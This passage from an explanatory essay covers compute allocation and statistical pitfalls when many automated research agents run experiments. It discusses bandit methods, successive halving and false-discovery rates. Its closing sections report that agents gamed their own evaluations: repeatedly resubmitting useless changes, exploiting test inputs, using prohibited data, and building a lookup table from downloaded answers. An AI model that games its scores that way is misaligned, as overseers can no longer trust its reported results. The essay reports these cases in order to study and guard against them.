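A laboratory could also avoid the problem by planning its final model at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁸, which would let it run many experiments close to the final size. The final model would use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent, by one rough estimate, to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. With enough automated researchers, the laboratory might make up that loss.

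Whether that would work depends on why past improvements favoured large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has more compute, so aiming lower would fail. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models precisely because budgets kept growing. A laboratory that stayed at one size might then find methods suited to that size, though nobody has tried this on purpose at the frontier.

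### Which questions can be divided

A compute budget can be split among many researchers when small models already show a measurable difference between the options being tested and the same option stays ahead as models grow. Comparisons of data filters usually meet both conditions, as do many changes to an existing architecture and searches for a learning rate across widths. Hundreds of researchers could work on these questions at once, using a few GPU-hours per run.

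A compute budget is harder to divide among tests of new architectures and optimizers, because each method needs its own tuning and a series of runs at several model sizes. If the series has to reach one billion parameters, the largest run alone takes about 135 GPU-hours. The example budget of 10,000 GPU-hours would then cover at most 74 such methods a week, even with no compute for tuning or the smaller runs.

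Researchers can't use small training runs to study abilities that appear only in large models. A laboratory can sometimes get around this by testing a short period of further training on a large model it has already trained, but every researcher then needs enough chips to hold that model.

The work of combining results is also hard to divide among researchers. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient, because some of the gains overlap. Fifty researchers can each test one change on a small model, but the laboratory still has to train a model with all fifty changes to measure their combined effect. If that effect is smaller than expected, checking every pair of changes for conflicts would take another 1,225 runs.

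## Dropping weak ideas early

A laboratory comparing fifty changes can test them all briefly, drop the ones that look worst, and spend the rest of its GPU-hours on the survivors. The one-round model comparing many small experiments with a few large ones left this option out, because it assumed the laboratory committed its whole budget before seeing any results.

Statisticians call the problem best-arm identification. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) describes the fixed-budget version. In this version, a laboratory has n ideas and enough compute for B tests. After each test, it sees a noisy score and chooses which idea to test next. When the budget runs out, it picks one idea, and only that final pick counts. This objective suits a laboratory because testing a bad idea wastes only compute, whereas a doctor comparing treatments for a severe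 disease also has to care how many patients receive the worse treatment during the trial.

### Gaps and hardness

The gap Δ of an idea is the difference between its true value and that of the best idea. Telling two ideas apart takes a number of tests proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the work. Adding this up over every idea except the best gives a measure of how hard the whole problem is:

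H = sum of 1/Δᵢ²

A second measure, H₂, is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², where i is an idea's rank from best to worst. It differs from the first by at most a factor of about ln(2n).

Suppose a laboratory has 64 ideas, and the best one leads the runner-up by 1 point on a benchmark and each of the other 62 by 4 points. Then H is 1 + 62/16, or about 4.9, and H₂ is 4. If the laboratory tests every idea equally often, its chance of a wrong pick depends on the number of ideas divided by the square of the smallest gap, which is 64/1² = 64. An equal split spends as many tests on each of the 62 weak ideas as on the one close rival.

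The advantage of adaptive testing comes from the ideas that are easy to rule out. If all 63 weaker ideas trailed by exactly 1 point, H would be 63, and there would be no theoretical guarantee of a large saving. With only two ideas, an equal split is the best strategy.

### Sequential halving

Audibert and colleagues proposed a method called successive rejects, which drops one idea at a time. With 64 ideas and 3,840 GPU-hours, counting one hour as one test, every idea gets 14 hours before the first rejection, and the last two get about 445 hours each in total. But the laboratory has to stop and compare results 63 times, once before each rejection.

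Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, needs far fewer stops. The laboratory divides its budget equally among log₂ n rounds. In each round it splits that share equally among the surviving ideas, then drops the half with the worse results. It repeats this until one idea is left. For 64 ideas and 3,840 GPU-hours, the schedule is:

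| Round | Ideas still in | GPU-hours per idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 640 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 640 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 640 |
| 5 | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| 6 | 2 | 320 | 640 |

An equal split would give every idea 60 hours. Halving gives 10 hours to each of the 32 ideas dropped in the first round and a total of 630 hours to each of the last two.

Suppose that a one-hour test has a random error of 5 points, and that the error shrinks with the square root of the hours. After an equal split, the runner-up in the example looks better than the best idea about 14 percent of the time. With halving, if the laboratory judges each round on that round's results alone, the best idea has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dropped in round 1 and about the same chance of losing the final. The rounds in between add almost no risk, so the total is about 1.2 percent. To match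 that, an equal split would need about 255 hours per idea, or 16,300 GPU-hours in total, which is more than four times the budget.

The general guarantee for sequential halving is that the probability of a wrong pick is at most of the order of

log₂ n × exp(−cB/(H₂ log₂ n))

where c is a constant. The factor in front is there because the laboratory can lose the best idea in any of the log₂ n rounds. Inside the exponential, B is the budget, and doubling it squares the exponential term, so a term of 1 percent becomes 0.01 percent. The log₂ n in the denominator is the cost of dividing the budget among rounds. H₂ describes the most dangerous round. When i ideas are left, each gets B/(i log₂ n) tests, while ruling out the idea ranked i takes about 1/Δᵢ² of them. The ratio of those two numbers is B divided by log₂ n × i/Δᵢ², and it is smallest where i/Δᵢ² is largest.

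The standard method assumes that every idea's results are equally noisy. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends it to ideas with different noise levels, which is more realistic when one change makes training unstable and another doesn't.

Halving also distorts the laboratory's records. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the mean score of an idea that didn't win underestimates its true mean on average. Further tests dilute a lucky first result, but an idea with an unlucky one gets no more tests, so the bad luck stays in its average. Many of the neglected ideas in old logs are therefore probably somewhat better than they look.

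### What no strategy can do

Researchers had long assumed that some strategy could push the error down to about exp(−B/H) on every problem. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, disproved this for the usual case, in which nobody knows H beforehand. They show that for any strategy there is at least one problem on which the probability of error is no lower than

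(1/6) × exp(−400B/(H ln n))

Because of the ln n factor, a laboratory that doesn't know how hard its problem is may need about ln n times the budget it would need if it knew, or about 4.2 times for 64 ideas. A laboratory can avoid this increase if it knows a good upper limit on H, perhaps from records of similar comparisons, or if it may keep testing until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) argues that working to a fixed budget is harder than testing to a chosen level of confidence by logarithmic factors at most.

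This formula is unsuitable for planning a budget because its constants are very loose and, with 64 ideas, its conditions hold only above roughly 50 million tests. It does show that successive rejects is close to the best possible general method, so a cleverer rule for dropping ideas can't save much more unless it uses extra knowledge about the ideas.

The problems that force this penalty have many ideas close to the best one, so a laboratory loses little by picking, say, the third-best. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, therefore study how likely sequential halving is to return an idea within some tolerance ε of the best. In one family of problems, where the gaps grow smoothly with rank, it needs on the order of 1/ε² tests, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many ideas there are. This is because doubling the number of ideas doubles the number of bad ones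 to rule out, but also the number that are good enough to choose.

The same paper covers laboratories with too many ideas to test each one even once. The laboratory draws a small random subset of ideas and runs halving on it, then adds larger and larger subsets as it spends more, dividing its tests equally among the subsets. Zhao and colleagues tried this on readers' ratings from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, with 4,389 to 6,509 captions per cartoon. After 4,000 ratings for a cartoon with 5,969 captions, the chosen caption's share of favourable ratings was about 0.11 below the best caption's, compared with 0.18 for the leading earlier method.

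### Cutting training runs short

In these results, testing an idea again means repeating the same test, whereas in model training, extra compute usually continues the same run from its last checkpoint. In 2016, Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar adapted halving to this case, under the name successive halving, to search for good training settings.

Researchers could train each of the same 64 ideas for 10 GPU-hours, then continue the better half to 20 hours, the better half of those to 40, and so on until two runs reach 320. Each run resumes where it stopped, so the total is 2,240 GPU-hours, compared with 20,480 for training all 64 for 320 hours.

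The laboratory still has to decide when to make the first cut. If it cuts at 10 hours it can try many ideas but judges them on little evidence, and if it waits until 40 it can afford far fewer. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, hedges by running several versions of the tournament, called brackets, on about the same budget each:

| First cut | Ideas started | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
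| After 10 hours | 64 | 2,240 |
| After 40 hours | 22 | about 2,280 |
| Never; every run goes to 320 hours | 7 | 2,240 |

Running all three brackets takes about three times as much compute as running one, but the laboratory can't do much worse than if it had known the right bracket and spent a third of its compute on it. Li and colleagues reported that Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as popular Bayesian methods on various tuning problems. Those methods trained every configuration in full, so much of the saving came from stopping bad runs. The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards.

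Both methods leave much of a large cluster idle. If each run in the 64-idea tournament occupies one GPU, the tournament lasts 320 hours, and only two of the 64 GPUs are busy for the last 160. Overall, the runs use 11 percent of the available GPU-hours. GPUs also sit idle at the end of each round until the slowest run finishes.

ASHA, an asynchronous version that Liam Li and colleagues published in 2020, removes both kinds of waiting. Whenever a chip becomes free, the program looks for a run that ranks in the top half of all runs that have reached its level so far, and continues it. If it finds none, the chip starts a new idea at the bottom level. The first promotions are often mistakes, because being the better of two runs is weak evidence, but each early mistake uses only another 10 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues reported that the method's speed grew in proportion to the number of workers,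 and they demonstrated it with 500.

ASHA keeps every chip busy only as long as someone supplies new ideas, so it suits a large staff of automated researchers well. With ASHA, the 62 chips that would sit idle waiting for the final in the synchronous tournament could screen 62 new ideas every ten hours.

### Slow starters

Halving assumes that a run that is behind now will probably finish behind. Suppose one method starts fast, with a loss of 2.0 + 1.5/√t after t GPU-hours, and another starts slowly, with a loss of 1.9 + 2.5/√t.

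| GPU-hours | Loss of the fast starter | Loss of the slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.47 | 2.69 |
| 40 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| 80 | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| 160 | 2.12 | 2.10 |
| 320 | 2.08 | 2.04 |

The slow starter would win a full-length comparison, but it is behind at each of the first four cuts. If most of the other ideas resemble the fast starter, the slow starter is dropped after 10 hours. Repeating the short runs wouldn't help, because the slow starter really is behind at that point. The guarantee for repeated tests therefore doesn't apply to training runs, where any guarantee has to depend on how quickly early results approach final ones.

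Real loss curves cross for ordinary reasons, as they did in the optimizer comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues. A high learning rate often makes a run look poor until near the end, when the rate comes down and the loss drops quickly. Comparing such a run at its halfway point with one whose rate has already fallen would underrate it.

A laboratory can compare complete short runs, each with its own full learning-rate schedule, instead of the first part of long ones. But it then loses the saving from resuming checkpoints. In the example, training every survivor afresh in each round would use 3,840 GPU-hours instead of 2,240. Hyperband's last bracket protects slow starters in a different way, by never cutting a run short, but it protects only those among its seven ideas.

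The laboratory can also measure how often it makes this mistake by randomly picking three of the 32 ideas dropped in round 1 and training each to 320 hours anyway. This uses an extra 930 GPU-hours. One check would reveal little, but after thirty tournaments the laboratory would have 90 full-length runs of rejected ideas and could tell whether its first cut comes too early.

### Many agents, few exchanges

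Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, calculate the parallelization penalty, the loss when many researchers work at once instead of in sequence. Each of N agents performs one test per unit of time. The agents work in R rounds, share all their results between rounds but not during them, and must agree on one idea at the end. The speed-up is the time the best single agent would need divided by the time the group needs.

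With one round, the agents never communicate, so each has to solve the problem alone and the speed-up is 1. Eshcar Hillel and colleagues, who introduced this problem in 2013, showed that a single exchange of results raises it to about √N. Tao and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of rounds, with a method whose speed-up is at least about

N^((R−1)/R)

apart from logarithmic factors.

In this model every new agent brings its own capacity to run tests, so N agents run N times as many tests a day as one. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't add capacity this way, so it has to consider the total compute the group needs. Relative to a single agent working in sequence, that is N divided by the speed-up, or N^(1/R).

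| Rounds | Speed-up, 100 agents | Compute relative to one agent | Speed-up, 1,000 agents | Compute relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 times | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 10 times | 32 | 32 times |
| 3 | 22 | 4.6 times | 100 | 10 times |
| 5 | 40 | 2.5 times | 251 | 4 times |
| 10 | 63 | 1.6 times | 501 | 2 times |

The compute columns show the parallelization penalty in GPU-hours. With 1,000 agents and one exchange of results, the laboratory uses about 32 times as much compute to find the best idea as one researcher working sequentially would. With nine exchanges, it uses about twice as much. These are approximate guarantees for the hardest problems, and an easy problem may take less compute.

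The number of rounds required grows slowly with the number of agents, N. Tao and colleagues prove that a nearly full speed-up takes at least about ln N/ln ln N rounds and that ln N rounds are enough. For 1,000 agents, ln N is about 7, and for 30,000 it is about 10. The messages can also be small, because an agent has to report only how many tests it ran on each idea and the sum of that idea's scores.

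All the tests within one round of sequential halving can run at the same time. In *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024) study hardware that runs tests in fixed-size batches, which may not line up with the rounds. They prove that, for n ideas, about 4 log₂ n batches are enough to pick exactly the same idea as running the tests one by one, if each batch is large enough to test every idea. With 32 ideas and 100,000 tests, 20 batches of 5,000 are enough.

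A shortage of chips makes it easier for agents to share results often. When 1,000 agents each submit a ten-hour experiment to a cluster with 100 slots, the experiments run in ten waves. If the agents fix all 1,000 in advance, they can't use the early results. Choosing each wave just before it starts lets them use the results of earlier waves and still finish in the same 100 hours. The agents would spend most of that time in the queue either way, so the parallelization penalty in this case comes from committing too early and is largely avoidable.

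Weak ideas are harder to drop early when testing them takes near-frontier runs. If each run takes a month, a laboratory can complete at most about twelve rounds a year, and a laboratory in a hurry will probably start several runs before it has learned from the previous run.

### Sharing measurements among agents

A laboratory can also treat the agents themselves as arms and give more compute to the ones that use it well. Wen and Liu (2026) propose a scheduler for this in *Autonomous Science Bench*, a test of AI agents that plan laboratory experiments. Its six campaigns are based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each, an agent orders measurements in several batches, then delivers a model that predicts the results of experiments it hasn't seen. So far the measurements come from stored data or a simulation. The scheduler is meant for a later version with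 a physical laboratory, where there won't be enough measurements to give every agent a full trial.

The scheduler works in rounds. Before the first round, it uses earlier trials on stored data to estimate each agent's chance of passing. It gives a full quota of measurements to each agent whose estimate is above a set threshold, starting with the highest, until capacity runs out. It assigns any remaining measurements one at a time, each to the agent where one more measurement is expected to most improve the final choice of agent. After the laboratory returns the results, the scheduler updates its estimates and sets new quotas.

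Suppose ten agents each need 48 measurements per round and the laboratory can make 192. An equal split would give each about 19, and no agent would complete a full trial. If three agents clear the threshold, each receives its full 48, and the other seven share the remaining 48. For the same reason, ten fully funded projects can be worth more than twenty half-funded ones.

The scheduler gives the earlier trials little weight so that new evidence can overturn its initial estimate. An agent that passed half of them might start with the equivalent of two successes and two failures, so one full success would raise its estimated success rate from 50 to 60 percent. If the scheduler gave the earlier trials ten times as much weight, the same success would raise the estimate only to 51 percent.

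Wen and Liu haven't yet tested the scheduler. Its most fragile part is a statistical model that predicts, from an agent's results on a partial quota, whether it would have passed with a full one. They plan to train that model on stored data and assume that the relationship will hold in a real laboratory. The scheduler also aims to find the best agent rather than to make the most discoveries along the way. A company that used it to ration chips would need to change that objective and watch for agents that keep getting little compute because their initial estimates were low.

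### Where research departs from the model

The theory assumes that each idea has a fixed payoff and is unrelated to the others. Research ideas are related, so testing one provides information about similar ones, and dropping a whole group early loses that information. In one campaign in *Autonomous Science Bench*, the task is to make predictions about four-metal oxide catalysts using only measurements of simpler mixtures. A strategy that spread its measurements evenly scored a median of 0.497, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.407 for one that concentrated on the best-looking mixtures. A laboratory that wants to understand which kinds of change work should therefore keep testing some ideas that it doesn't expect to be the best.

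Related ideas can also fill the final rounds. In an enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 successful designs, more than the 190 required, but they covered only 142 distinct families, fewer than the 175 required. If variants of one idea fill all eight places in round 4 of a halving tournament, the remaining 1,920 GPU-hours go to choosing between near-copies.

New ideas arrive while the tournament is under way. One that appears before round 4 faces rivals with 70 GPU-hours of results each, and giving it the same would cost more than its share under an equal split. ASHA deals with this by letting ideas enter at the bottom at any time. Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, study an endless supply of ideas, all drawn from the same unknown distribution. To find one that is within a tolerance ε of the top fraction η, with probability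 of failure δ, their method needs a number of tests of the order of

ln(1/η) × ln(1/δ)/(η ε²)

By this formula, reaching the top 1 percent takes twenty times as many tests as reaching the top 10 percent. The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much research taste is worth. If better judgement raises the share of proposals that are good enough from 1 to 2 percent, the number of tests needed falls by more than half.

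The budget may also change, as it did when OpenAI moved research chips to its image generator. Zhao and colleagues describe a simple safeguard for a laboratory that doesn't know when it will have to stop. The laboratory runs halving on a small budget, then again on twice as much, and keeps doubling. Once the first run ends, the laboratory always has a current winner, chosen by a run that used at least about a quarter of all the compute spent so far.

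The biggest difference is that researchers improve ideas in response to results. A change may score badly after 10 GPU-hours because of a bug or a poor learning rate, and someone who reads the training log can often fix it. The arm's value then changes partway through the tournament, which none of these guarantees allow for. Before the first cut takes effect, agents could read the logs of all 32 losing ideas and enter any repaired version as a new idea. Reading the logs uses no compute beyond the agents' own inference. Some systems periodically replace their weakest research agents with copies of the strongest, so each cut preserves a line of work and everything the agent has learned from it.

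## False discoveries when many researchers run small experiments

A laboratory that drops weak ideas early still has to decide whether the remaining ones work. A small experiment can miss an idea that works or give a positive result for one that doesn't. When a laboratory runs a thousand small experiments, even a low false positive rate produces many false discoveries.

### The share of true findings

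Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work and 950 do nothing. Its tests have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, so it accepts about 48 useless ideas, whatever the size of its experiments. The number of working ideas it finds depends on statistical power.

| Power | Working ideas accepted | Useless ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
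| 50% | 25 | about 48 | 34% |
| 20% | 10 | about 48 | 17% |

If random error shrinks with the square root of GPU-hours, a test with 20 percent power takes about a tenth of the compute of one with 80 percent. The budget for a thousand small tests would cover about a hundred larger ones, which would give positive results for four working ideas and five useless ones. The thousand small tests would give positive results for more than twice as many working ideas, but also for ten times as many useless ones.

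Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula for medical research. Let R be the ratio of working to useless ideas among those tested, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power. Then

share true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

A positive result is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α. In the example, R is 50/950, or 0.053, so even with perfect power only 51 percent of positive results would be true. An R this low is plausible. The logs in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) contain 45 changes that the agents kept and 592 valid ones that brought no improvement, which is a success rate of 7 percent even if all 45 were real improvements.

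Ioannidis also allows for bias, the share u of would-be negative results that come out positive because of flawed design, analysis or reporting. In an AI laboratory, a bug in the scoring code could cause this. With 80 percent power and a u of 10 percent, the laboratory accepts 41 working ideas and 138 useless ones, and the share of true findings falls from 46 to 23 percent.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that the argument is partly circular because the model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, replied that the equations work with any significance level, not just 5 percent. In practice, a laboratory should consider how strong each result is. An idea that beats the baseline by five standard errors deserves much more trust than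 one that barely passes.

### Many agents testing the same idea

Ioannidis argued that findings become less reliable when many teams work on the same question and each reports its own successes. If n teams test an idea and one positive result is enough for a claim, the share of true claims is

R(1 − βⁿ) / (R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

Suppose ten agents each run a test with 20 percent power on every one of the 1,000 ideas. At least one agent reports success for 45 of the 50 working ideas and 381 of the 950 useless ones, so only about 10 percent of the ideas with a reported success actually work.

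Averaging the agents' ten results for each idea avoids the problem, as it does for duplicate tests in the one-round model. The average gives the same statistical power as one experiment ten times as large, about 81 percent. The laboratory then accepts 41 working ideas and 48 useless ones, using the same compute.

### How much of a measured gain is real

These calculations sort ideas into those that work and those that don't. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reconsiders this framework for effects that vary continuously, a more realistic assumption for changes to a model. It is then useful to estimate how much of a measured gain is real.

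In the one-round model, with an average effect of zero, the expected true effect is r² times the measured one, where r is the experiment's fidelity. The factor r² is the share of the variance in results that comes from real differences between ideas (τ²) and not from random error (kτ²/c):

τ² / (τ² + kτ²/c) = 1/(1 + k/c) = r²

At a fidelity of 0.71, half the measured gain is real on average, so a measured improvement of 2 percent reflects a real improvement of 1 percent. At a fidelity of 0.10, about one hundredth is real, and the same measurement reflects a real improvement of 0.02 percent. These fractions also apply to the best of a thousand results, but the best result is larger than a typical one, so it overstates the real gain by a larger amount.

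If the average idea has an effect of μ instead of zero, the expected true effect shrinks towards μ and equals μ + r² × (measured effect − μ). When μ is negative, the laboratory should adopt an idea only if its measured gain exceeds −μk/c. With μ = −0.5τ and k = 100, that threshold is 0.5τ for a 100-hour experiment and 50τ for a one-hour experiment.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of shrinkage on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers scored every version on 600 questions not used for selection. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were improvements. When the winner was chosen using 16 questions, its true advantage over the average rewrite was 1 to 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. In one run, the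 uncorrected advantages were off by 5.0 points on average, and shrinking them reduced the error to 0.6 points.

In their model, all four rewrites are compared with the same current version, so a lucky or unlucky score for that version makes all four comparisons wrong by the same amount. Shrinking each rewrite's estimate towards the group average doesn't remove this error.

### How much identical runs differ

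A training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds give different results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites Bouthillier and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that variation from data sampling, initial parameters and the choice of settings can change which method wins a comparison. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one model 2,100 times with different seeds and found substantial differences in the results.

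Recent measurements show the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tune with identical data and settings but different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test. The error bars researchers usually print cover only the sampling error. According to *SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, improvements in that field are typically 1 to 3 percent, and many fall within one standard deviation of run-to-run noise.

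Results also vary because the same agent can take a different approach each time it runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. On their accuracy measure, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When two agents using the same model were compared with three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time.

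They use a common approximation for the number of runs each side needs:

16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

To detect a difference of one standard deviation with 80 percent power in a two-sided 5 percent test, each side of the comparison needs 16 runs. If the difference is a quarter as large, each side needs 256.

In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents tuned the training of a small language model. The paper reports a noise level of 0.001 and an accepted improvement of 0.00042. If 0.001 is the standard deviation of a single run, confirming that improvement by the formula would take about 90 runs of each version. The agents confirmed it with a second seed. They also had reason to believe it because the change let the model complete 2.2 percent more training steps. Their total improvement, about 0.017, was far too large to be noise.

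### Audits of agents' improvements

Many automated research systems use a loop, often called autoresearch, in which an agent edits a program, runs it and keeps the edit if the score improves. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested how often such a loop accepts a useless change. They renamed a variable, which doesn't affect what the program does, and compared one run of each version. The loop accepted the rename 8 times out of 20.

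An agent that is allowed to keep resubmitting a useless change will eventually get it accepted by chance. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the change has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Zanolini and Le describe a contest in which the submitted program determined its own test inputs, and participants could change the inputs without changing what the program did. According to the contest's organisers, 19 of 400 accepted submissions did nothing more than exploit this.

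*PACE* (2026) audited agents that modified themselves whenever a noisy score went up. The agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on average, and 72 to 100 percent of these turned out to be false improvements when rechecked without random sampling. On the smallest model, the accumulated changes lowered true accuracy by 4.9 points.

Results also drift back towards the average on retesting. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), researchers reran tasks that an agent had failed, without changing the agent, and its success rate on them rose from 46.4 to 50.8 percent. On tasks it had always solved, the rate fell from 100 to 92.9 percent. A laboratory that tests a repair only on failed tasks will therefore see an improvement even if the repair does nothing. Comparing new results with the original ones, instead of rerunning the old version as well, would have reversed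 22 of 60 decisions about which changes to keep. Similarly, in *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model that received no training scored 0.280 instead of zero on a common measure of what models gain from self-improvement.

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose every false improvement. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined a spreadsheet test whose scoring program counted every formula as an empty cell, so agents could presumably gain points just by writing numbers instead. Gains of 29 to 38 points on this test were reproducible, so repeating the runs couldn't reveal the fault. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs used data that the rules prohibited. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a laboratory that picked the best score without checking the code would have picked one of them.

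Few studies let readers check for these problems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that 73 percent of the self-improvement studies it reviewed reported a single run or didn't report how many runs they used. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that papers on research agents release code more often than they provide evidence that someone verified their claims.

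### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

Noisy scores can also stop a long search from making progress. Earlier studies found that research agents got worse when they ran for longer, and attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the agents adapted their solutions to the particular data used for scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cause was noise instead.

Their system of eight parallel agents attempted 30 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The researchers measured its percentile rank, the percentage of competition entries that its solution would have beaten. In one version, the agents split the data themselves, varying the split between attempts, and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the split in advance. Agents trained on 80 percent of the data, and a separate program scored each solution on another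 10 percent and gave the agents only the score. The final 10 percent stayed hidden throughout the search and was used only to choose the winner.

| Average percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agents that scored themselves did not improve after the first day, despite running for 48 more hours on eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours to hidden evaluation, although the averages in their results table give slightly larger gains of 15.0 and 19.7.

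They argue that the cause was noise, not memorization. True performance kept rising over time when the winner was chosen by its score on the 10 percent that guided the agents' search, whereas overfitting to that 10 percent should have made the results steadily worse. Choosing by the unseen 10 percent made little difference. A perfect choice, based on the true test scores, would have added only about four points at 24 hours.

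This is good evidence against memorization in runs of this length, but it doesn't show that random noise caused all the harm. Hidden evaluation also prevented agents from misreporting their scores and limited the effect of bugs. In one case, a bug in an agent's own evaluation code produced a perfect score, which ruined the rest of the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that overfitting may become a problem when agents have more compute.

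Hiding scores doesn't stop agents from finding the answers elsewhere. On a second set of 20 tasks, the system beat the best recorded result on 11, but when the researchers read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. On a test of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the published answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to confirm each positive result with fresh seeds. In the first example, if one small test uses one unit of compute, screening 1,000 ideas at 20 percent power uses 1,000 units and leaves 10 working ideas and 48 useless ones. Repeating the same test on all 58 takes only 58 more units, but eight of the ten working ideas fail it. A confirmation test with 80 percent power takes about ten units per idea, or 575 in total, and leaves eight working ideas and about two useless ones. This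 raises the share of true findings from 17 to 77 percent and uses 58 percent more compute than screening alone.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies and also warned that replication needs adequate power. If one idea works for every ten that don't, and at least three of ten studies of the same idea are positive, the finding is true 74 percent of the time when each study has 20 percent power and 90 percent of the time when each has 80 percent power.

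Confirmation should exclude the original result, because averaging it with one new run keeps half of any lucky gain. It should also include new runs of the old version, unless the laboratory already has many. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) limits the compute needed by testing in stages. Its agent first judges each change on one seed, adds a second seed only if the first is inconclusive, and retests the best result before reporting it.

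Shrinking the estimates takes almost no compute once the laboratory knows how noisy its experiments are. It can measure the noise by running an unchanged program repeatedly. Twenty such runs of ten GPU-hours each would use 2 percent of the example budget of 10,000 and give the standard deviation to within about 16 percent, compared with about 40 percent for four runs. If every experiment is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which idea ranks first, but the laboratory can use the shrunken estimate to judge whether that idea is worth adopting.

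A stricter approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted ideas that are useless. To lower that share to 10 percent in the example while keeping 80 percent power, the laboratory must cut its false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, which takes 1.9 times the original compute per test. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests so that even one false discovery is unlikely, takes 3.6 times the original compute. With tests at 20 percent power, no threshold would help, because one strict enough to reach 10 percent would reject nearly every idea.

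The correction has to cover all the agents' experiments together, because a thousand agents can each follow the 5 percent rule and still produce 48 false discoveries between them. It also has to allow for agents that learn from earlier scores on the same test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, handle this by telling the agent only which changes passed and dividing the permitted error among all the comparisons that could arise under any sequence of past decisions.

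That division makes the thresholds extremely strict. With eight proposals per round and a total error allowance of 5 percent, each proposal gets 0.16 percent in the first round. By round 50, after three adopted changes, each proposal's allowance is about a hundred billion times smaller. But the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect only about doubles, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the allowance.

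Held-out final selection uses very little compute, since the laboratory only evaluates finished models on data the search never used. It does require setting data aside, 20 percent in AIRA2. Small held-out sets also give imprecise estimates. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. The held-out data should also resemble the conditions in which the laboratory will use the model. The flight-delay programs kept only a third of their improvement when the researchers tested them on flights from the following year.

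A shared record of failures is the remedy that uses the fewest resources. It shows how many tests the agents have run, which the false-discovery calculation requires, and lets them pool results for the same idea. It also shows when a change passed only on its fourteenth attempt. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, kept a full log of an agent's search and then ran a held-out test, so that readers could distinguish robust improvements from ones that fitted a particular sample. Agents can write these records automatically, but someone has to recognise when two differently worded entries describe the same idea.

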